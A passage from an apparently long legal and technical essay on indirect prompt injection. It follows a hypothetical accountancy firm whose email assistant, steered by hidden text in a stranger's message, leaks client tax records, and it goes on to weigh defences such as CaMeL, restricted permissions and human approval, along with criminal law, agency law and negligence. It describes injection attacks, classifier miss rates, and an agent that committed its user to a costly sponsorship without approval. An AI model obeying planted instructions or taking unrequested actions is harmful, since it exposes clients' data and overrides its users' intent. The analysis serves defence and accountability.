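In the accountancy firm's case, the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. The planner writes a program that fetches today's messages, has the reader summarise them and displays the result. The hidden text in the stranger's message may well lead the reader to try to search for tax records. But the reader has no search tool, and the program contains no step for searching or sending, so the 2,000 clients' records stay where they are.

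CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but does not guarantee that a summary is true. The stranger's text might still make the reader describe a fraudulent invoice as urgent, as in the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, and someone at the firm might then pay it.

Many useful requests do require sending something. Suppose the firm asks the assistant to send a client the tax return that the client requested this morning. The planner can write the steps in advance, but some details, such as which year's return to send, must come from the client's email. CaMeL attaches a record to each piece of data, stating where it came from and who may read it. Before the program sends anything, a rule written by the developer checks those records. If the address comes from the firm's own client list and the return belongs to that client, the message can go. If the address came from a stranger's email,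 the software can refuse or ask the user. The records derive from the capabilities that Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler, since they tie permission to particular data and its destination.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, against 84% for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes the agent slower and more expensive. CaMeL is likely to have the most trouble with requests where the plan depends on what the emails contain. It can easily handle "Summarise today's mail", but "Deal with whatever came in today" is a poor fit because nobody can list the steps before reading the messages. Somebody also has to write and update the rules for each tool.

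Whether a seven-point loss is acceptable depends on the product. For an assistant that holds thousands of tax records, it seems acceptable, at least if the figure carries over from simulated tasks to a real office. A small software company may find the engineering work a bigger obstacle than the lost tasks.

Simpler measures would also have stopped this leak. The developer could have blocked the agent from sending to new addresses for the rest of a task once it had read a message from outside the firm. Or it could have used ordinary code to check each recipient against the client list. The common agent toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited don't require such a check by default, so the developer would have had to add it. A recipient check doesn't block other outbound channels, such as the image requests in EchoLeak, and it interrupts legitimate work whenever the firm writes to someone new.

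### What the user or deployer can do

The accountancy firm cannot retrain the model or redesign the assistant, but it can decide what the assistant can access and do. To summarise the day's mail, the assistant needs to read that mail, but it does not need permission to send messages or search years of correspondence. Lumenova AI's *AI Agents Are Under Attack* (2026) asserts that most business agents have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta from their first day. Lumenova is a vendor and offers this as a general observation, but it is plausible because broad access makes an assistant convenient.

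Removing one of the three usually means losing a feature. A read-only assistant can still summarise and draft, and a person can press "send". The firm could also keep tax records out of the mailbox, which would limit the damage from stolen passwords too. Some of these choices exist only if the developer offers them. If the assistant works only with full access to the mailbox, the firm can only choose whether to use it. An employer that deploys an assistant to its staff can restrict it centrally, but individual employees often cannot restrict it themselves.

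The other common precaution is for a person to approve each message before it goes out. Its effectiveness depends largely on what triggers the request for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that tells the model when it must stop and ask. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions, but without injections. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised outside messages from 12.9% to 8.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was already low and fell only slightly, from 1.7% to 1.4%. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A written policy works only when the model recognises that it should ask, and an injection may stop it from doing so. Code that halts every outgoing message for approval does not rely on the model's judgement.

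Even then, somebody has to read the request. The best evidence comes from programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask for permission by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

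An Anthropic experiment measured how often people stop dangerous commands mixed in with the requests they are asked to approve. According to the website Hyrax, the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Approvals also take time. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the automatic mode completed about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

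Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and an outside test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios in which it was unclear how much the user had authorised. The classifier missed 81% of the risky actions, partly because some were file edits that it did not check. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's came from commands that were dangerous on their face, whereas the danger in these scenarios depended on context. The same is often true of email leaks. An accountancy firm sends out tax records every week, and the stranger's message was wrong only because nobody at the firm had asked for it. A human reviewer who typed "summarise today's mail" has an advantage here, because they know that the task did not involve sending anything.

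That advantage does little good if the reviewer has already clicked "approve" fifty times that morning. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with about 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them. An email assistant could therefore ask for approval only when a message goes to a new address or carries client records, and could show the recipient and the attachments prominently. An accountant would then have a fair chance of noticing that 2,000 tax records were about to go to an unknown address. The developer decides whether approval requests work this way, and the firm can review only what the developer chose to show.

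## Why is it not enough to hold the attacker liable?

The stranger who wrote the hidden text is most plainly at fault for the accountancy firm's leak. This attacker has probably committed a crime in both the United States and England, although the main American offence doesn't fit the facts neatly. The victims would also have several civil claims, but they can recover their losses only if they find the attacker, enforce a judgment where the attacker lives, and seize enough money.

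### The American hacking statute

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which imposes both criminal and civil liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The offence closest to an email leak is obtaining information by deliberately accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Roughly, the first phrase covers an outsider with no right to use the computer, and the second covers an insider who may use part of a system but takes information from another part.

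The Supreme Court read the rule for insiders narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). As Wu (2026) recounts in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Van Buren, a police sergeant, accepted payment to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to search. His department's policy forbade searches for that purpose, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the policy restricted only his reasons for searching. The test is whether the gates are "up or down", meaning whether a person can enter a given area of a system, regardless of motive. The Court warned that a wider reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

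*Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article Khanna published in the Cornell Policy Review as an undergraduate, argues that these rules do not cover indirect injection. In the accountancy firm's case, the stranger sends an email, which anyone may do. The assistant then opens the email, searches the mailbox and sends a message, all kinds of action the firm has permitted. The stranger never goes through a gate, and the assistant goes through only open ones. The assistant also cannot have the intent that the offence requires. Khanna concludes that Congress should extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorised system act outside its user's objectives.

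Van Buren helps the attacker less than this argument suggests. The sergeant misused a valid login, whereas the stranger had no right to read anything in the firm's mailbox, so it is hard to see how the stranger could claim authorisation. The difficulty is whether the stranger "accesses" anything, since the stranger got somebody else's software to do the searching.

### Whether the stranger "accessed" the mailbox

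A federal appeals court ruled on a related problem in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon's site at a user's request. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September it rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

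If an agent is only a tool, its lack of intent doesn't matter, and a court has to look for the human who used it. That answers part of Khanna's argument. The firm asked for a summary and did not intend a search for tax records, so the stranger is the obvious candidate.

But the same ruling also gives the stranger a defence. Shumaker's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court held that this exchange alone did not amount to access by Perplexity. The stranger also sent instructions and received data while other people's machines did the work in between. The court also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

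I don't think a court would have to accept that defence.

Perplexity's users had asked for its help, and the judges worried about exposing ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI assistant. Neither point applies to an attacker who hijacks an assistant. The court also limited its decision to the facts before it and acknowledged that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

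The best reply to Khanna is that causing a program to act can be enough for liability. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to United States v. Morris (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a CFAA conviction over a self-replicating program. Morris did not have to log in to each machine because the program spread on its own through university, government and military computers. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote the code that ran, whereas the attacker here wrote only text that the targeted firm's own assistant acted on.

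SQL injection, in which the attacker types commands into a form, is closer in this respect. The database has permission to read its own records, so every gate is open to it, yet the legal scholar Orin Kerr treats the attack as unauthorised because it defeats the form's intended function. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that prompt injection deserves the same treatment. Kilovaty was writing about people who type prompts into a chatbot to get forbidden output, so the argument needs some care when applied to an email agent. Access is easier to prove against those people because they deal with the system directly, but they usually have permission to use the chatbot, whereas the stranger had no permission to use the firm's mailbox.

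The law of physical trespass also supports liability. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, cites decisions that treat entry by trickery as entry without permission. In another case, an employee who had a key to his employer's home to feed the pets committed trespass by using it for a different purpose. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, applies the same idea to shared passwords, so that someone who borrows an account holder's credentials has authority only while acting as that person's legal agent. By analogy, the firm gave the assistant access so that it could summarise the mail, and a search on the stranger's behalf was outside that purpose.

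In the case of the pets, though, the trespasser held the key, whereas here a program held it, so a prosecutor would have to attribute the search to the stranger. A general federal statute, section 2(b) of Title 18, may allow this. It punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if they did it themselves. The stranger would clearly have committed a crime by searching the firm's mailbox personally, so the case for criminal liability looks stronger than Khanna allows, although the wording leaves room for a defence.

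Another CFAA offence, which does not require access, applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary language qualifies, but "information" seems broad enough to include the text of an email. The larger obstacle is that the CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The 2,000 tax records are still intact in the firm's mailbox, so this offence would better fit a stranger who made an agent delete them.

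In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions for hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud committed with AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), specifically mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". It cannot create a new offence, and this wording covers only access that is already unlawful, so it does not resolve Khanna's objection. The order may make prosecutors more willing to test that objection in court.

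### The English offence

In 1984, hackers got into the Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mail, and the case exposed England's lack of a law against hacking, according to Lawtons' *What is the Computer Misuse Act?*. Parliament responded with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*.

Under section 1, a person commits an offence if they act with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, and the act "causes a computer to perform any function". This wording suits injection much better than the American statute's does. The stranger's email causes a computer to search the mailbox, and the stranger intends to obtain what it finds. The intent need not concern any particular data, so it does not matter that the stranger could not know exactly what the mailbox held.

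Section 17 defines the remaining terms broadly. A person can secure access by having data copied or output, and that access is unauthorised if the person neither controls it nor has consent from someone who does. The firm consented to its assistant running searches for the firm's own purposes, which is not consent to access by a stranger. Section 1 does not require the attempt to succeed, so an email that made a computer do something but produced no tax records could still be enough if the sender had the necessary intent and knowledge.

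California's computer-crime statute can also apply to someone who knowingly causes unauthorised access. Whether Khanna's gap exists may therefore depend on where the case is prosecuted.

### Fraud and trade secrets

Fraud law does not depend on who accessed the computer. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes that use deception and electronic communications to obtain money or property. It would fit the fake invoices that Sublime Security found, whose senders wanted about $88,000. A leak of personal records is less straightforward because a prosecutor would have to show that the attacker used deception to try to get money or property.

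Trade-secret law may help when the leaked data is commercially valuable. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, explain that federal law prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation and electronic espionage. The means need not be illegal in themselves. In a 1970 case, a court found it improper to take aerial photographs of a chemical plant under construction, even though nobody had trespassed.

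Trade secret law protects information only if it derives economic value from being secret and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. The export of customer contract dates and revenue that Varonis's test agent sent to an impostor could plausibly qualify if the data had been real. The accountancy firm's tax records are a weaker candidate because they are mostly sensitive for personal rather than commercial reasons. A firm that gave an assistant access to its secrets and let it act on strangers' emails might also struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

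Bush and Gray describe a lawsuit in which OpenEvidence, which runs a medical information service, alleged that its competitor Doximity used prompt injection to extract confidential instructions from OpenEvidence's AI system. Doximity replied that the information could not be secret if any member of the public could get it by asking. OpenEvidence dropped the trade-secret claim and relied instead on unauthorised access and business torts. The case is on hold for mediation, so it provides no ruling on prompt injection. Even a judgment would have left much of the email problem open, because the case concerned questions put directly to a chatbot.

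### Court sanctions for hidden prompts

Judges punished people for hidden prompts in 2026, but for misconduct in litigation. In May, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500) for putting white-on-white text in a petition. The text instructed any AI system reading the petition to contest it only superficially. The court's AI tool detected and blocked the text, but the judge held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted it.

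In August, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, a plaintiff without a lawyer, for putting tiny white text in his filings to steer AI systems in his favour. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports that Elliott called it an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The court did not use AI to review filings, but the judge noted that other people in a case might. The judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically.

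These decisions enforce duties that lawyers and litigants owe to a court. Neither required proof that anyone had accessed a computer without permission, obtained private data or suffered a loss. The stranger who emailed the accountancy firm owed no such duty, so the decisions are poor precedents for prosecuting that person. The judges could also identify the culprits easily, because they had filed the documents in their own cases.

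### Why civil claims rarely produce money

A victim who identifies the attacker has several possible civil claims. The CFAA allows some victims to sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but the losses that count are mainly the costs of responding to the intrusion and of interrupted service. The firm could therefore include the cost of its investigation more easily than a client could include money lost to later identity theft. Bush and Gray add fraud, unfair competition and trade-secret claims, depending on the circumstances. In England, the Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue, but the clients could bring claims for breach of confidence or misuse of private information.

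Identifying the attacker is often the hardest part of holding them liable. An attacker needs only an address to write from and somewhere to receive the data, such as the Gmail account and Google Form used in the tests described earlier. A court can order an email company to disclose who opened an account, but the records may contain a false name and a masked IP address. If the attacker sent the message from a hijacked account, the records may lead to another victim. If the leak goes unnoticed, the firm might not start looking until the useful records have been deleted.

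Even if the firm finds the stranger in another country, an American or English judgment is not automatically enforceable there. The firm would generally need help from the local courts, and some may refuse. The stranger may also have spent or hidden the proceeds, or never had anything close to $400,000. For a single client who lost $200, even a lawyer's first letter could cost more than the claim is worth. A conviction would not solve this, because an order to repay victims also depends on the offender having assets.

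A victim has a better chance of holding the attacker liable when the attacker is a competitor, a former employee or an opponent in a lawsuit. Such a person may be easy to identify and have money or a business to protect. OpenEvidence, for example, could sue Doximity, a known company, in an American court. But injection is also open to attackers who are hard to identify or sue, and criminals who can choose targets anywhere in the world have good reason to be among them.

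The 2,000 clients will therefore probably seek compensation from the accountancy firm, and the firm from the developer and perhaps the model provider. These businesses have known addresses and may have assets or insurance. None of them wanted the leak, and the stranger deceived the firm through its own assistant, but the developer and provider may have been careless in supplying something so easy to deceive. Whether the stranger's crime relieves any of them of liability is a separate question of negligence law. The Perplexity ruling does not protect them from such claims, since the court expressly declined to decide whether a company could avoid tort liability for its agent's actions.

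## Is the user answerable for what a deceived agent sends?

The 2,000 clients know the accountancy firm, and the message containing their tax records came from its address. The firm will say that it asked only for a summary of the day's mail. Under current American and English law, the firm is probably not liable just because its assistant sent the message, but it can't escape liability by blaming the assistant. Its liability depends mainly on what its own people did and promised.

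### How the law treats people who act for others

Agency law applies when one person acts for another. The person who delegates is the principal, the person who acts is the legal agent, and anyone the legal agent deals with on the principal's behalf is a third party. When a homeowner asks an estate agent to sell a house, the homeowner is the principal and the buyer is the third party.

The standard American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules that courts have developed. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires the principal and the legal agent to both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

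A legal agent can commit the principal to a bargain mainly through actual or apparent authority. The legal agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. They have apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes they have authority because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop privately tells its sales manager to stop giving discounts but leaves the manager in the job. A customer who doesn't know about the instruction can normally hold the shop to a discount the manager grants.

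Other rules cover wrongs such as carelessness or breach of confidence. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for a wrong that the legal agent commits with actual authority, or that the principal later approves. Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or controlling the legal agent. Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. For example, a delivery company pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist, although it never authorised careless driving.

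### Software as the user's instrument

The Restatement does not extend these rules to software. According to a comment on section 1.04, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "at present" "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Still, Kolt finds an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be a legal agent today.

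For contracts, American statutes on electronic transactions treat a program as a tool that can't itself be liable, though the person who uses it can be. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, although the program is not a legal agent. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either business knew its terms. According to the official commentary, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

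The best-known ruling on a misleading chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

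Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

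*Moffatt* held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness, not automatically for a fault of its chatbot's. That is narrower than the idea commentators sometimes cite it for, that companies answer for whatever their AI does. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision does not bind American or English courts.

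California has removed a similar excuse by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), these defendants cannot use the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. If the clients sued in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the assistant had acted on its own.

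AB 316 does not create a new liability, though. The clients would still have to establish a legal ground for their claim and prove that the firm caused their loss. The firm could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were more at fault. The statute also doesn't set out how a user, a developer and a model provider should share a loss. Nor does it clearly rule out the defence that a stranger deceived the assistant, which differs from the defence that the assistant acted by itself because it blames a person.

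### Why the rules on bargains do not settle a leak

Apparent authority protects only people who reasonably believe that the principal has authorised the act. The stranger appears to be the third party because they received the firm's message, but they knew that the firm had not authorised the disclosure and used hidden text for that reason. The stranger could no more claim a right to the tax records than a thief could to goods that a tricked warehouse worker handed over.

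The clients can't use apparent authority either, because they never dealt with the assistant or relied on anything it wrote. Moffatt, by contrast, bought plane tickets because of the chatbot's answer.

The assistant also lacked actual authority. The firm asked for a summary, and a stranger's text could not enlarge that request because authority has to come from the principal. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's general point that someone who holds delegated power can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. This describes the confused deputy in legal terms, since the mail server checked only what the assistant was able to do and not what the principal had allowed, which is what matters in agency law.

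This distinction helps the firm because section 7.04 covers authorised wrongs. Even if a court treated the assistant as a legal agent, the section would not apply to the leak unless the firm learned the facts and approved the message afterwards. Section 7.05 is more useful to the clients because it concerns the principal's own carelessness. Ordinary negligence law can apply to the same conduct without treating the assistant as a legal agent.

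The rules on contracts would matter more if the injection had produced an order. Suppose the hidden text had made the assistant order twenty laptops from the firm's usual supplier for delivery to the stranger, and the supplier had shipped them in good faith. The supplier would compare the assistant to a faulty ordering program, whose mistakes are normally the responsibility of the business that runs it. The firm would compare the order to one that a thief placed from a stolen account. The electronic-transactions statutes don't settle which comparison is right. The supplier's seems stronger if the firm had regularly let the assistant place orders, because the supplier then had good reason to trust this order.

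### The employee who leaked and the employee who was fooled

Vicarious liability is a more promising comparison for the clients, because it can cover conduct the employer never authorised. The leading English case on an employee's data leak is WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020.

Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning he had received in 2013. Later that year, Morrisons asked him to send payroll data to its outside auditors. He did, but he kept a copy, and in 2014 he put the details of nearly 100,000 employees on a file-sharing site. More than 9,000 of them sued. Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

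The test was whether the leak was so closely connected with what Skelton had authority to do that it counted as part of his ordinary work. The Court held that it was not. Morrisons had asked him to send the data to its auditors, but the opportunity this gave him to publish it was not enough. His motive also mattered, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against his employer rather than trying, however wrongly, to do his job.

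The first part of that reasoning could help the accountancy firm, which could argue that giving the assistant access to the mailbox to summarise messages only created an opportunity for the leak. But the second part doesn't fit, because the assistant had no grudge and the hostile purpose belonged to the stranger, who did not work for the firm.

A closer comparison is a payroll clerk who sends a file to a fraudster posing as the chief executive. The clerk is trying to do the job and believes the request is genuine. An English court would probably treat that mistake as part of the clerk's work. The Restatement draws a similar line, placing conduct outside the scope of employment when the employee acts on an independent course with no intention of serving the employer. Software may not have intentions in this sense, but a deceived agent's position is much more like the clerk's than Skelton's.

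Even this comparison is incomplete, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. If the fraud would have fooled any careful clerk, the clerk was not negligent, and the employer is not vicariously liable for negligence. To use the analogy, a court would have to decide whether the assistant was careless. By human standards it clearly was, since a bookkeeper who found white text in a stranger's email telling the reader to send out every client's tax records would be very unlikely to comply. But a program has no legal duty to take care, so a court would have to create one before it could find a breach.

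### The UK statement on AI harms

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement that rejects this step. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with the liability of people who did not set out to cause harm. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the relevant conclusion, which is that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does because AI is not a legal person. The statement doesn't bind courts, but Laura Gallagher of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential.

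An employer can still be vicariously liable for a person who wrongfully uses AI at work. If a partner at the accountancy firm carelessly gave the assistant access to years of tax records, the clients could base their claim on the partner's conduct without proving anything about the assistant's. The human decisions before the leak therefore matter more than what the assistant did.

The final version of the statement also covers non-delegable duties, which a person cannot pass to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. Someone with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm they had to prevent, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. This would be a powerful argument for the clients if it applied, but English courts have kept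 the category small, and an accountant's duty to protect client records does not obviously belong in it. A promise of confidentiality in the firm's contract with its clients may be a better basis for a claim.

The statement's treatment of attackers is harder to apply. According to Whittaker, a company that develops or deploys AI will probably not have to pay when a bad actor misuses it, unless the AI was plainly dangerous. The company probably will have to pay for foreseeable harm that the AI causes by acting autonomously. A leak through injection fits both descriptions, because a bad actor caused it, but the assistant's user was honest and the assistant took harmful steps that nobody at the firm had requested. The firm would argue that the attacker was responsible, while its clients would emphasize that the assistant acted autonomously.

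The clients have the better argument if the danger was well known. "Misuse" most naturally means using a tool to harm others, as when a fraudster writes scam emails with a chatbot. An email assistant exists to read messages from strangers, so it has to cope with hostile ones. By 2026, model providers were publishing success rates for this attack, which makes it difficult to call the harm unforeseeable in general, though a small accountancy firm may have known much less than its suppliers did.

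According to the statement, a careless user is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The statement also allows the defence of contributory negligence, which reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. This defence is of little use against the clients, who did not use the assistant, but the software company could raise it if the firm sued for its own losses.

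The statement excludes data protection law, under which the clients may have separate claims against the firm. Its conclusions are therefore only part of the answer under English law when a leak involves personal records.

### Whether agency law is still a useful guide

Scholars disagree about whether agency law is worth consulting if a program cannot be a legal agent. They disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because none of those discussed here thinks that courts can simply apply the existing rules to software.

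Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens". People have delegated work for centuries, and the law has had to deal with delegates who know more than their principals, misread instructions or serve someone else's interests. Under the duty of confidentiality, for example, a legal agent must not use the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes, which is what the assistant did with the tax records. Kolt also sees section 7.05 as a model for liability, because it covers how people select, train and supervise a legal agent, and a comparable rule could cover companies that design and deploy AI agents.

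Kolt sees a danger in taking the analogy too literally. A principal's liability for a legal agent's wrongs depends partly on control, so the less a user controlled an AI agent, the less the user might have to pay. Businesses would then have a reason not to supervise their agents. Kolt also quotes Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law stops being useful when a system acts beyond its authority, which is when the difficult liability questions arise. Prompt injection is a clear example, since the user never authorised the harmful act.

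Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use the law to specify which harms to avoid and which goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do so. Agency law limits a person's authority through duties and penalties. For AI agents, Desai and Riedl propose relying partly on APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. An interface with no way to send mail limits an assistant more reliably than a duty would. But an interface enforces only the limits built into it. The accountancy firm's assistant made a properly formed request to send an email, and the software had no rule against sending to that recipient.

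*Agents Aren't Agents* is more sceptical. Agency law assumes that a legal agent serves one principal with undivided loyalty, but an AI agent follows rules from the user, the developer and the company that trained the model, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. This makes it unclear who the principal is. In one of several arrangements the paper considers, a literary agency uses AI to pitch manuscripts for its authors, and the agency is the legal agent. In another, a programming tool updates a user's blog under the user's name, and no agency relationship exists. The accountancy firm's assistant is closer to the blogging tool because it writes from the firm's own address.

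The paper also explains why employers' liability is a poor fit. Courts decide whether an employee was acting within the job using tests, such as personal motive, that don't translate to software. Since AI agents rarely pursue interests of their own, it would be more natural to treat all their deviations as part of the job and hold the companies that provide them fully responsible. The paper warns, however, that those companies can limit their responsibility by contract, or ask users to approve an agent's actions and then present the harm as the user's decision. If someone at the accountancy firm had clicked "approve" on the message without reading it, the firm would find it harder to argue that nobody there had authorised it.

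Yao's framework, a proposal for how courts could apply existing doctrines, is the most specific about who should pay. It sorts interactions between people and AI into three categories.

| Category | What happens | Who would pay under Yao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply |
| Joint planning | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice that a person follows | Depends on who controlled the means, or on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty |
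| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that the user never endorsed | The developer, under strict liability for a defective design |

Yao illustrates joint planning with a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay that amount, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. The hirer is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods, so Yao would look first to the company that let the agent make large commitments without confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend money might share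 the blame.

Yao chooses a category by looking at the step that caused the harm. One test is whether the agent's log contains a chain of steps connecting that act to the user's goal. In the accountancy firm's case it would not, because summarising the day's mail doesn't require sending tax records to an outside address. The leak would count as drift, so the firm would not be answerable for the assistant's conduct and the developer would be strictly liable.

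The label fits the facts only loosely. Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", a departure from work for purely personal purposes. Skelton's leak was a frolic, but the deceived assistant was more like the payroll clerk, and none of Yao's four main cases involves an attacker who supplies the new aim. Treating the leak as a frolic also protects the firm more than the comparison with employees justifies, since an employer is usually answerable for a careless clerk whom a fraudster has fooled. A stronger argument for Yao's allocation is that the developer could have required confirmation before the assistant sent records to a new address.

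The result could also change with the wording of the request. If the firm had typed "deal with whatever came in today", sending documents in reply to an email would have been a plausible way to carry out the task, and the leak would look more like joint planning. The firm's liability would then depend on how much control it had kept or knowingly given up. The main evidence would be the log, which in this case the software company probably holds. If the records were missing or selective, Yao would let a court draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging.

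## When is a leak after injection negligence, and whose?

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The 2,000 clients have a plausible case on all four points against the accountancy firm, at least in American states that recognise a duty to protect data. Their evidence of carelessness may be stronger against the developer, but they would struggle to show that it owed them a duty, and a claim against the model provider would be harder still.

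There seems to be no reported negligence decision about an injected agent. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The closest precedents are cases in which a person sent the data at an impostor's request or by mistake.

### Whether the firm owed its clients a duty

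In January 2017, an employee of TransPerfect received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. It asked for payroll information and W-2 forms (annual US tax statements) for all current and former employees. At least one employee sent them, unencrypted, to criminals. In *Sackin v. TransPerfect Global, Inc*, the federal judge Lorna Schofield (2017) refused to dismiss the resulting negligence claim. She held that employers must take reasonable precautions with the personal data they require from employees. Employees cannot realistically withhold the data or protect it once the employer has it, and they suffer most of the harm if it leaks. The employer is in the best position to prevent a leak, and potential liability gives it a reason to do so.

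The employees blamed the company for failing to train its staff, install firewalls or set rules for deleting old records. Schofield did not need to decide whether the person who answered the email had been careless. The accountancy firm's clients can likewise base their claim on the firm's own precautions, without asking whether a program can be careless.

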